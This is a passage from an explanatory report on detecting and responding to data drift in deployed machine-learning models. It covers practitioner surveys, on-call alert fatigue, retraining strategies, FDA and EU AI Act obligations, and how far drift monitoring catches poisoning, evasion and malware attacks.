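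Some problems are also split between groups. False alarms count as overhead, but the difficulty of choosing a threshold, which causes many of them, counts as set-up. Missing labels belong to the smallest group, but the cost of labelling data counts as overhead. Naveed and colleagues conclude that data quality and missing labels were not a major concern, but this is hard to justify when so few people answered and the label problem is split across two groups. If each respondent named about one obstacle, 8% would be two or three people.

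The answers suggest that monitoring tools need too much work before they are useful. One respondent said a tool had very limited functions and each new monitoring requirement took a long time to implement. Another could not find ready-to-use tools for small systems. About two thirds of respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, where an engineer who spends a month connecting a monitoring tool may have no colleague to take over their other work.

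The improvements respondents wanted fit these complaints. Automatic set-up of monitoring received 19% of the choices, and better monitoring of model performance 18%. Explanations of faults and their causes came last with 7%, although recommended fixes, which would require some understanding of the cause, received 12%. People who are still struggling to install a monitor would understandably want help with that first.

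The earlier survey helps to fill the gap left by people who do not monitor, because all its respondents were asked about problems. The most common problems with monitoring were having to build one's own tools, choosing suitable measures and lacking experience. Kalinowski and colleagues analysed 112 answers about monitoring, the fewest for any of the seven stages of a project and less than half of the 249 about understanding the problem and its requirements.

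This doesn't necessarily mean that monitoring causes few problems. Respondents reported that only about 45% of their projects had reached production, which left many respondents with little to monitor. Their lack of experience may also explain why almost 75% considered monitoring relevant but only about 30% considered it difficult. Zimelewicz and colleagues suggest that ready-made platforms might also have made monitoring easier, but only 29% of respondents worked for organisations that followed established practices for running models, such as automated retraining and deployment.

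### Engineers on call

Interviews with 18 machine learning engineers who run models every day show how alerts can become a burden. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues conducted the interviews, which lasted 45 to 75 minutes each, during the 2021–2022 academic year. They published the results in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). Both papers describe the same engineers, so they should count as one study.

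Six of the engineers described on-call shifts, which software companies also use for websites and other services. One engineer has primary responsibility for a model for a week or two. If a user complains or part of the pipeline fails, the engineer opens a ticket, a record of the problem that colleagues can follow. At the end of the shift, the engineer writes a report on the main faults and how the team fixed them. Four interviewees also worked with minimum performance standards, such as 95% accuracy for a model that sorts images. These standards show clearly when a system is failing, as long as somebody knows the correct answers.

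Many of the automated checks were simple schema and range checks. One engineer gave the example of data that should cover all 50 US states but contained only 40. Checking each record separately would not reveal the missing states, so the engineer has to know what a complete dataset looks like.

Engineers found it harder to decide when a measurement should trigger an alert. One said that companies could easily build the infrastructure, but "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the alert thresholds. Five interviewees described what happens when the colleague who chose the thresholds leaves and nobody else understands them. Their accounts give some support to Leest and colleagues' argument for recording such knowledge. Some companies tried commercial monitoring services instead, but two engineers complained that the statistics were hard to interpret or act on.

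Engineers often set alerts on every feature and prediction. With so many tests running, some received more alerts than they could investigate. One engineer who worked on recommendation systems typically ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% did not need immediate action. This engineer could remember only one alert in years that had required someone to get up at night. According to Shankar and colleagues, too many false alarms led teams to silence alerts, which could hide real drops in performance.

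An alert can be correct without being urgent, and gradual drift may never be urgent on any particular day. If a model loses half a percentage point of accuracy each month, an engineer on a two-week shift sees a fall of about a quarter of a point, which is easy to dismiss. If every engineer dismisses it, the model loses six points in a year, even though each decision was reasonable. No such case appears in the interviews, but short shifts and the habit of ignoring alerts would make one likely unless somebody also reviews the longer trend.

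Experienced engineers generally preferred filtering the alerts themselves to reducing their number. They had learned which patterns were normal, so they could learn something about the system even from a false alarm. New colleagues lacked this knowledge. At one advertising company, they dreaded their first two shifts and did not know where to look, so the company had them accompany an experienced engineer first. The method works, but it makes monitoring depend on the memory of a few people.

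The same company was working on a second model to filter the alerts according to how often engineers had acted on each type. This should save time if engineers ignored an alert because it was useless. But if they ignored a useful alert because they were tired or did not understand it, the filter would learn to hide it, and nobody would then see it often enough to correct the mistake.

Late labels also made monitoring harder. An engineer at a financial company always waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes received none, so a fault could go unnoticed for two weeks. Another described a two-to-three-year effort to build a process for people to label live data as often as possible. At a marketing company, freelancers labelled about 20 cases a day.

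With twenty labels a day on randomly chosen cases, the marketing company would usually detect a fall in its model's accuracy from 95% to 90% within a week or two. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take roughly half a year, because chance alone would move the measured accuracy by more than one point in most weeks.

Some faults triggered no alerts. The engineer who ignored most alerts also recalled a feature with several named values, half of which had been missing for "a long time". Shankar and colleagues found that most faults engineers described were specific to one system, which makes it hard to write standard checks that would catch them.

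All 18 engineers were responsible for models in production, 16 worked in the United States, and the first group came from the researchers' professional networks. Their companies are therefore likely to monitor more than most. However, other interviews support their complaints about alerts. Naveed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by other researchers in which 13 practitioners asked for meaningful alerts that did not overload them and said drift detection was unreliable.

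### Where research and practice diverge

Naveed and colleagues have also published two reviews of the literature on monitoring. The 2025 review covers 136 works, of which 100 are formal academic publications and 36 are grey literature, such as blogs, white papers and websites. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 sources, 57 of them grey literature.

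The two reviews and the survey of 91 practitioners are not independent. All six researchers on the 2025 review also worked on the 2026 review, and five of them conducted the survey. The reviews probably share some sources too, because both cover academic and grey literature on the same subject. Any agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

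The 2025 review found that the literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face, and that automated, customisable monitoring is scarce. The 2026 review reports broad and largely automated support for observing systems, detecting problems and communicating the results. It adds that people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alerts and responding to them, which may explain why the two reviews seem to conflict. For example, a tool can run a drift test automatically every night after an engineer has spent three weeks choosing what to test. The later review also includes more descriptions of tools, which may make automation look more common.

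The engineers in the interviews had trouble with the same tasks that the 2026 review found least automated. They could calculate a statistic, but they didn't know which threshold to use or what an alert meant. Most of the experiments described earlier addressed other problems, such as which statistical test detects a given change most often. Better tests could reduce false alarms, but a new engineer would still need to be told why a colleague had chosen a limit of 10%.

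Evidence from live systems is also scarce. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool.

| How the source evaluated its method or tool | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 24 |
| Live production | 9 |

Only about one in nine therefore reported a test in live production, even though the review included only methods that practitioners had developed or used, or for which there was evidence of real-world deployment. A test on benchmark data alone was not enough for inclusion, so a count of all research on drift detection would probably find an even smaller share of live tests.

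A tool with no published evaluation may still work well. A company can test its own tool without having any reason to publish the results, and much of the grey literature is written to explain or sell a product. But buyers have little independent evidence for comparing products. The review also excluded grey literature whose terms restricted its use in research or comparisons with competitors, so it may have missed some commercial tools.

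Naveed and colleagues also found that monitoring concentrates on inference, the step where a model turns an input into an answer. They divide a production system into layers, including data preparation, inference, the computers that run the model, and the business process that uses its answers. Another layer exists only in systems built around AI agents. None of the 94 sources covered the whole system.

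This gap matters because a fault can begin in one layer and cause harm in another, as in the earlier example of corrected device scores. A monitor on the model alone would show only that the model was flagging fewer purchases. To trace the fault, an engineer would need to connect that drop to the other team's correction and the later fraud notices.

It is unclear why practitioners still struggle with drift when researchers have long studied it and tools can detect it. Naveed and colleagues say their survey did not collect enough data to tell whether the cause is lack of awareness, immature tools, cost or something else. The interviews suggest that the cause is the effort of choosing thresholds and interpreting alerts, at least for engineers who already use such tools. For companies that do not monitor at all, lack of experience and the need to build their own tools seem more likely explanations,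 but none of the researchers asked them directly.

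## What should follow an alarm?

After an alarm, a team should first limit any ongoing harm, then find the cause before deciding whether to change the model. Retraining suits concept drift, but it is unnecessary if only the frequency of each answer has changed, and it can make things worse if the data pipeline is broken. A fixed retraining schedule can miss sudden changes, and a drift alarm doesn't reflect what retraining costs, so neither is enough on its own to decide when to retrain.

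### When the model is already doing harm

If a fraud classifier suddenly starts blocking one in five honest customers, the shop cannot wait a week for a diagnosis. It can go back to an earlier version of the model, use a simpler rule, or have people decide. Engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues replaced faulty models with simpler, older or retrained ones, and five of the 18 kept fallback models ready. One thought it was important to always keep some model running, even a "less economic" one.

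Going back to an earlier version of the model helps if the harm began with a new release. It is unlikely to help if customers have changed, because the earlier version learned from even older data. Nor will it help if both versions use a broken data column. Before going back, the team should check whether the trouble started when a new model went live.

Adding a rule can fix an error faster than replacing the model. One engineer's system for recognising names in text kept misidentifying the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. Replacing the model would have meant relabelling its training data, so the engineer added a rule that compared spellings. Such rules tend to accumulate, and another engineer considered it too risky to remove old ones even after the model had improved. It would be sensible to record why each rule exists and when to review it.

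*Matchmaker* (Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes Scouts, a Microsoft system that used machine learning to send network faults to the right team. When its accuracy became unstable, people took over. They were more accurate than the unstable model, but slower and more expensive. In the paper's cost calculations, people took over when accuracy fell below 75% of the maximum possible and continued until the model recovered. To notice the recovery, a team has to keep running the model in the background and compare its answers with the correct ones.

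### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Useful check | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fault | Error logs and recent changes to source tables | Repair the pipeline and correct the stored records |
| Covariate shift | Whether the model is still accurate on each kind of case | Often none, or more labelled examples of kinds that used to be rare |
| Label shift | A labelled sample of flagged and unflagged cases | Recalibrate the scores |
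| Concept drift | Whether familiar inputs now have different correct answers | Retrain on new labels |

Looking for a pipeline fault first makes sense because this check needs no labels and a fault would distort the other checks. A team that finds several faults can use the method by Leest and colleagues, described earlier, to estimate the gain from each repair.

For label shift, the team can correct the model's scores without training it again. Odds are the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. If the fraud rate goes from π_old to π_new, then

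new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

When fraud falls from 10% to 2% of purchases, each purchase's odds of being fraudulent are multiplied by (2/98) / (10/90), or about 0.18. A purchase that the model scored at 50% now has about a 16% probability of fraud. To block only purchases that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, the shop has to raise its threshold on the model's original scores from 50% to about 84%.

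Recalibration takes minutes, but it leaves the ranking of purchases unchanged, so it cannot help the model recognise a new type of fraud. If fraud seems rarer only because it has started to look like honest purchases, raising the threshold will let even more of it through. Checking a sample of unflagged purchases first would probably prevent this mistake.

Concept drift requires new labels, because a model trained on old examples learns a pattern that no longer holds. But a shop with 1,000 purchases a day and a fraud rate of 2% has only about 140 frauds from the past week, and may not yet know about all of them. Training only on that week's data would lose older patterns that still hold. Scouts trained on all past faults but gave older ones steadily less weight. Until enough labels arrive, a rule or human review may have to cover the new pattern.

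### Retraining on broken data

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 purchases come from new accounts, and 20 of these are fraudulent. The other 900 come from older accounts, and 18 of those are fraudulent. A failed table join then resets the recorded age of half the older accounts to zero. The data now contain 550 purchases from "new" accounts, of which 29 are fraudulent, so the fraud rate for new accounts seems to have fallen from 20% to 5.3%.

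A model retrained on these records learns that new accounts are fairly safe. While the fault lasts, 5.3% is the right average for a recorded age of zero, so the model may look well calibrated. If the team has also updated its reference data, the drift alarm will stop, and there may be nobody looking for the fault. When somebody repairs the join, the model will give genuinely new accounts a risk of 5.3% instead of 20%. The repair will appear to have caused this error, although the retraining introduced it.

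Shankar and colleagues warn that if a model learns from bad data, all its future predictions become unreliable. This is too strong for a small error in a minor feature, but automatic retraining does increase the danger. Eight of the engineers they interviewed ran model tasks such as prediction or retraining in the same scheduled pipeline as data preparation. One retrained every day so that performance would not suffer for longer than a day. Daily retraining could also train the model on bad data before anyone had investigated the alarm.

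A team can reduce this risk by making retraining stop automatically when data checks fail. It should also keep the previous model and test the new one on records from before the suspected fault. If the fault is permanent, for example because a supplier has stopped providing a field, the team should retrain on data without that field.

### Learning from the model's own decisions

A pipeline can work perfectly and still produce misleading labels, because in many applications "today's predictions are tomorrow's training data", as Shankar and colleagues put it. In the earlier example of concept drift, the classifier missed 78 of 100 frauds. Suppose customers report half of the missed ones and the shop records the rest as honest. Its data then have only 61 of the 100 frauds labelled as fraud, and a model retrained on them underestimates the frequency of the new type of fraud by about half.

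Blocking purchases causes a different error. The classifier in that example also flagged 45 honest purchases. If the shop blocks every flagged purchase and records it as fraud, the next model will learn to repeat these 45 mistakes, and its measured accuracy will not reveal them.

The shop could let a small random share of flagged purchases through to learn whether they are fraudulent. With 10,000 purchases a day, the classifier would flag 670. Letting 2% of these through would give about 13 labels a day, and roughly four of the purchases would be fraudulent. If each fraudulent purchase cost the shop $100, the labels would cost about $400 a day. Each label would count 50 times in training, because it represents 50 flagged purchases.

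Doctors who respond to a sepsis alert may prevent the illness it predicted. The record then shows a patient with worrying signs who never developed sepsis, and a model retrained on many such records could learn that the signs are harmless. A hospital could hardly ignore a random share of its alerts to obtain labels unaffected by treatment, but it would at least need to record who received early treatment so that its analysts could account for it.

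### How often to retrain

Many teams retrain on a schedule. Among the interviewed engineers, the interval ranged from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific way of choosing it. One described the choice as "finger to the wind". At another company, training took three to four hours, so engineers started the next round when the last one finished.

A simple model shows what the choice involves. Suppose each retraining costs C, and the daily loss from an ageing model starts at zero and grows by a every day. If the team retrains every T days, the losses in each period add up to about aT²/2, so the average daily cost is

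C/T + aT/2

Retraining more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when its slope, −C/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives T = √(2C/a). If C is $2,000 and a is $10, the best interval is 20 days.

| Days between retrainings | Retraining, per day | Loss from ageing, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | $25 | $425 |
| 10 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 20 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
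| 40 | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 80 | $25 | $400 | $425 |

Retraining at half or twice the best interval costs only 25% more. The best interval depends on the square root of a, so a team could misjudge a by a factor of four and still pay at most 25% more. A rough guess may therefore be good enough if losses really grow steadily. Daily retraining is the best choice in this example only if each retraining costs about $5, which is plausible for a small automatic job but not if an engineer has to check every new model.

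Late labels add a cost that more frequent retraining cannot remove. If labels take 30 days to arrive, a newly trained model is effectively 30 days old, and its daily loss starts at $300 instead of zero. The best retraining interval is still 20 days, but the total cost rises from $200 to $500 a day. Getting labels one day sooner would save $10 a day.

The model of steady decay fails when losses jump. Suppose that three days after a retraining, a change to the checkout page adds $500 a day to the losses. If the team waits 17 days for the next scheduled retraining, the change costs $8,500. If an alarm leads to a $2,000 repair after two days, the total cost is $3,000, including the repair. The model also doesn't fit the seasonal errors described earlier, which shrink again without retraining.

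Mallick and colleagues show that frequent retraining does not prevent sudden losses of accuracy. They studied Scouts for 50 weeks and, for 68 days, a second Microsoft system that predicted how heavily customers would use virtual machines. Microsoft retrained Scouts every week and the second system every day, but accuracy still dropped by up to 40%. The drops were much smaller in the second system, but the two systems did different work, so this does not show that daily retraining was the reason.

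### Retraining in response to drift

A team could instead retrain only when something has changed. *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates* (Do, Gaspers and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy of this kind, developed at Amazon Alexa, which uses a drift detector to avoid the computing and manual work of retraining at fixed intervals. But if every alarm led straight to retraining, weekly false alarms at $2,000 each would cost about $286 a day, more than the best schedule in the table.

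*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) compares drift detectors with methods that take costs into account. Its measure adds the cost of retraining to the cost of wrong predictions, in units where 1 is the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong. The comparison uses five real datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and photographs of wild animals, and two artificial ones.

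Their own method uses the results of earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be. It then compares cautious estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. The table shows the results on electricity prices when one retraining cost 0.9 or 0.1 of these units. ADWIN is the adaptive-window detector described earlier, and CARA is an older method that accounts for costs.

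| Method | Retrainings at 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Regol and colleagues' method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained once on average whether the cost of retraining was high or low, because its rule does not include that cost. That was too often when the cost was high and not often enough when it was low. Changing ADWIN's sensitivity can help, but a team would not know in advance which setting suits its costs.

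CARA had a slightly lower cost than Regol and colleagues' method on flight delays, and the difference was significant in their own test. This contradicts their statement that their method consistently did better than the others on all seven datasets. On several other datasets their method's lead was tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 for detecting false reviews. Its lead was clearest on electricity prices and the animal photographs, though they ran only three trials on the photographs.

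They also prove a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If T is the number of periods, α is the cost of one retraining in the units above, and L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained on consecutive datasets, the best number of retrainings is at most T − √(α/L). With eight periods, a cost of 0.9 and an L of one percentage point, this limit is below zero, so the team should not retrain at all. At a cost of 0.1, it should retrain at most four times. In practice, L is hard to know in advance.

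The experiments assumed that the team had a history of earlier models and that each period's labels were available before the next decision. In fraud and credit, labels often aren't available that soon. The experiments also included no pipeline faults, so the method addresses when to retrain after a team has ruled out a repair. For most teams, a reasonable policy is to retrain on a schedule and investigate when an alarm fires, rather than retrain automatically.

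### Choosing among earlier models

Matchmaker, the system that Mallick and colleagues proposed, can respond to some changes without waiting for new labels. It keeps a separate model for each of several past batches of data (seven in most of the experiments) and chooses one for each new case.

To choose a model, Matchmaker trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort similar cases into the same groups. It ranks the past batches by how many of their cases fall into the new case's groups. It also ranks the models by how well they predict the most recent labelled batch, then combines the two rankings and uses the top model. If this morning's network faults resemble those from five weeks ago, it can use that week's model immediately.

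On Scouts, Matchmaker lowered average operating costs by 18% compared with the existing system, partly because people had to take over less often. On the virtual machines, costs fell by only 1%, and average accuracy was slightly lower than with the existing method. Costs could fall despite the lower accuracy because some errors were more expensive than others. When the paper appeared, Microsoft was deploying Matchmaker for Scouts but keeping the existing method for the virtual machines.

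The second ranking may have contributed little. Without it, accuracy on Scouts was 89.0% instead of 89.2%, a difference much smaller than the reported uncertainty of about one percentage point. Matching new cases with similar old ones seems to have produced most of the benefit. Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent a drop in accuracy when a pattern first appears. It therefore suits recurring changes, such as seasons, better than new ones, such as a new type of fraud.

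### Releasing the replacement

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, so many companies release it gradually. Ten of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described releasing models in stages, often starting with a test system or a small group of users. At some companies, the first live stage handled 1% of traffic. Even where retraining was automatic, engineers checked the results themselves before moving a model to the next stage.

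Ten engineers described adding recent failures to their test data, so that a new model had to handle cases the old one had got wrong. At one company, three people met every week to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected more examples of the same kind. Testing on past failures helps stop old faults from returning, but a test set made up mostly of such cases would no longer show how the model performs on ordinary ones.

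A small release reveals some problems much sooner than others. If the shop sends 1% of its 10,000 daily purchases to a new fraud model, the model receives 100 purchases a day, about two of them fraudulent. If the new model flagged half of these purchases, the team could see that within a day, but it would need months to learn whether the model caught 80% or 90% of fraud. The team could run both models on all purchases but act only on the old model's answers, then check the cases where the models disagree.

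### Planned changes to medical devices

In some fields, a company also needs permission to change its model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including some software, and significant changes can require another review. A manufacturer that has found the right remedy for drift may therefore have to wait before releasing it.

Since December 2022, device manufacturers have been able to get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, they do not need to submit a new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA can require the plan to include performance standards, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended after a change.

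The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers describe the specific changes they plan, explain how they will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation should cover data management, retraining, performance tests and updates. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts. The recommendations are not binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new submission.

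For example, the maker of a sepsis model could plan to recalibrate it when the share of patients with sepsis changes, and specify how accurate the new version must be on recent patients. Nobody writing such a plan in 2019 would have foreseen how COVID-19 would change what a fever indicates. A plan to retrain the model on recent cases might still have covered the necessary update, but only if its tests and limits suited the new patients.

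The law also requires the device to remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes. This requirement suits optional improvements better than corrections for drift, since a model that needs yearly retraining to stay accurate may not remain effective without it. The statute does not specify how long the unchanged device must remain effective, but a manufacturer should not rely on future retraining to make up for a device that is inadequate when it goes on sale.

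### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and these plans could include the fallback models described above.

The same article covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The requirement clearly applies to a model that updates itself from its own decisions, but it is less clear whether it applies to a model that engineers retrain by hand every few weeks, even though the labels can be just as biased.

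Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must follow a written plan and actively collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life, including data that the organisations using it may supply. A hospital or bank may hold the correct answers that the provider needs, so the two organisations should agree early about who will send what and how to protect personal data.

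These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

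Many drifting models will remain outside these rules. The Act's 2024 list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it would probably not cover the shop's classifier. For covered systems that continue to learn, the Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

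## Can monitoring for drift also catch attacks?

Monitoring for drift can catch an attack that changes a large share of a model's inputs, outputs or training labels. It will usually miss an attack that involves only a few cases, and it cannot show whether a change was deliberate. In malware and fraud detection, adversaries cause much of the drift, so drift monitoring and security overlap more than elsewhere. But retraining on the data that set off an alarm may let an attacker influence the next model.

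### Attacks too small to change a distribution

If an attacker alters 50 of the million requests a model receives in a day, a monitor that compares distributions will probably miss the attack. Even if all 50 fall in the same bar of a histogram, they would raise its count only from about 100,000 to 100,050, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 300. With two samples of a million requests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm only when the gap between their cumulative distributions reaches about 0.0019, and 50 requests can add at most 0.00005. To add that much, an attack would have to alter about 1,900 requests, all in the same direction. A range check could catch a single altered request if it contained an impossible value, but an attacker has good reason to choose valid ones.

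Crude poisoning is easier to detect. If 10% of 100,000 training cases are frauds and someone relabels 3,000 of them as legitimate, the fraud rate falls to 7%, a drop about 30 times larger than chance would typically produce. If the attacker relabels only 50 frauds of one kind, the rate falls to 9.95%, which is well within normal variation, yet the new model may learn to let that kind of fraud through. Even the larger drop could be mistaken for a real decline in fraud until somebody checks the labels.

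The same applies to model stealing. An attacker who sends 200,000 random queries in a day will probably change the distribution of inputs, but the theft of the BigML model described earlier took only 1,150 queries.

Monitoring smaller groups can help. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating abusive text, criticises existing methods for often treating drift as a property of the whole dataset, and adds separate signals for harmful content and for the risk of model errors. If the 50 altered requests all ask for refunds above $5,000, and only 200 such requests arrive each day, they make up a quarter of that group. However, the team has to choose the groups in advance, and each additional test can raise false alarms.

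*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* includes a simulation in which monitoring without labels failed completely. The simulation used about 590,000 online transactions and relabelled more and more frauds as honest, without changing the inputs, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The monitors' readings did not change at all. This follows from the limit of label-free tests described earlier, so the simulation does not measure how often real attacks escape detection. The paper calls this scenario evasion, in which a fraudster makes continuing fraud look honest, but changing labels is closer to poisoning.

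### Signals that drift tests leave out

| Attack | When a drift test can help | Other useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of many records | If altered values or labels become common | Where each record came from and who labelled it |
| Poisoning aimed at a few cases | Rarely | Tests on trusted cases, review of labels |
| Evasion | If many altered inputs arrive | Human review, later reports of errors |
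| Model stealing | If the queries are numerous and unusual | Query logs for each account |
| Membership inference | Rarely | Query logs for each account |

Query logs can reveal behaviour by a single customer that does not show in total traffic. The BigML attack sent 1,150 queries in about ten minutes, which is a lot for one customer even if it is a tiny part of the day's traffic. An attacker could spread the queries over 115 accounts, at ten each, and the team would then have to link the accounts through a shared device or payment card. A high count also does not prove theft, since a customer testing new software may send thousands of queries.

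Data provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. Suppose one of a shop's data suppliers provides 500 of its 100,000 training records and labels 100 honest purchases as fraud. The overall fraud rate rises from 10% to 10.1%, but that supplier's rate rises from 10% to 30%. A similar comparison between labellers might have exposed the workers described earlier who sabotaged training labels. Provenance is less useful if the attacker submits data through the same channel as every other customer.

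Human reviewers can find attacks that look normal in every statistic, but random sampling is a poor way to find rare ones. A review of 1,000 requests out of a million would include at least one of the 50 altered requests only about 5% of the time. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to examine about 58,000 requests. They would use their time more efficiently by reviewing the requests that could cause the largest losses or that look least like the training data.

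*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) tests a monitor that raises an alert for unfamiliar recordings instead of letting the detector judge them automatically. Some alerts were for faked speech and others were for genuine recordings that had drifted, so a reviewer would still need to tell them apart.

### How TESSERACT changed the measurement of malware drift

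Malware authors change their programs to escape detection, so malware detectors face deliberate drift. Two studies from 2018 and 2020 remain useful for their methods, although newer work has superseded their figures.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined why published malware detectors seemed nearly perfect. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and ran two tests on two well-known detectors. One test split the apps at random into ten parts and tested the detectors on each part after training them on the other nine. The other trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years.

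| Detector | F1, random splits | F1, true time order |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Random splits inflate the results because they let a detector train on programs newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split will probably put at least one member of each family in the training data. A deployed detector has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

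An unrealistic share of malware can hide the problem even if the apps are in the right order. MaMaDroid scored 0.96 in true time order when 90% of both the training and the test apps were malware, but a program that called every app malware would score 0.95 on the same test. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require that the test data contain a realistic share of malware and that all the training apps be older than the test apps. The malware and harmless apps in each test period must also date from the same time, or a detector may just learn to tell old apps from new ones.

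They also compared how much labelling was needed to keep DREBIN up to date. Monthly retraining on every new app raised its average F1 over two years from 0.58 to 0.82, but required 71,988 labels, or about 100 a day. Labelling only the 1% of apps DREBIN was least certain about took 709 labels, about one a day, and raised the average to 0.71, more than half the improvement from full retraining. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

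### Transcendent and the rejection of uncertain cases

A system can also reject a detector's answer when an app looks unfamiliar. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) proposes one such system, called Transcendent. The detector first gives an answer, such as "harmless". Transcendent then calculates the share of earlier harmless apps that were at least as unusual as the new one. If 20 out of 1,000 were, the share is 0.02. If the threshold for harmless apps is 0.05, the share is below it, so Transcendent rejects the answer and a specialist can examine the app.

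What counts as unusual depends on the detector. For DREBIN, an app is more unusual the closer it lies to the boundary between malware and harmless apps. The researchers set a separate threshold for each class, chosen to maximise F1 while rejecting less than 15% of apps.

They used 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, again with about 10% malware. They trained DREBIN on the first year and tested it month by month on the other four years. The table gives the average F1 for two versions of Transcendent and for a simpler method that rejects apps according to the detector's own probabilities.

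| Method | All apps, no rejection | Kept apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent, ten data splits | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Transcendent, one data split | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Detector's own probabilities, ten data splits | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Transcendent was clearly better at separating reliable answers from unreliable ones. The F1 score of zero shows that DREBIN would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misjudged every rejected app, but F1 ignores harmless apps that a detector correctly recognises, so DREBIN may have been right about many of the harmless ones.

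Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, fewer than the 80 a day that an average company could label by hand, according to an estimate the researchers cite. But their dataset contained only about 142 apps a day. At the same rejection rate, an app store that received 10,000 apps a day would have to examine almost 1,900.

Transcendent judges each app separately, so it can catch a single unusual app that would not change any histogram. It offers less protection against malware that closely resembles ordinary harmless apps, because such malware would look typical and pass.

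### Malware results from 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets, which cover a much longer period, confirm that malware detectors decay. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015. They trained four common types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

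| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As the model missed more malware, it also wrongly flagged fewer harmless apps. A team judging the model by app developers' complaints would have thought it was improving. Part of the fall in F1 may reflect the smaller share of malware in some years, but the proportion of malware missed does not depend on that share. Few companies would leave a detector unchanged for a decade, so the last row measures how much the apps had changed rather than how well companies detect malware.

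*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also found a clear decline over time. Combining several kinds of information about an app worked better over long periods than using the best single kind. The kinds also agreed with each other less as time passed, and a team might be able to use this as a warning before labels arrive.

*Moirae* (2026) reports a detector that stayed much more accurate over time than older ones. The older detectors, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, deteriorated badly, and one fell from 92% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. Moirae, a system of cooperating AI agents, stayed between about 87% and 92% without any training on labelled apps for the task, although it missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. The comparison may be unfair to the older detectors. If the models behind Moirae's agents were trained on material published after 2021, that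 material may have included information about the malware in the test, which is the kind of future knowledge that *TESSERACT* was meant to exclude.

Some drift in malware detection is not caused by adversaries. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) tested a detector on packed files, whose contents a tool has compressed or encrypted. Its F1 fell from 99.5 to 72.6 out of 100, and the change mainly affected harmless software. Using the detector's own probabilities to reject uncertain cases tended to let through more wrong answers than other methods did, which agrees with the earlier results for Transcendent.

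### Fraudsters and changes in the business

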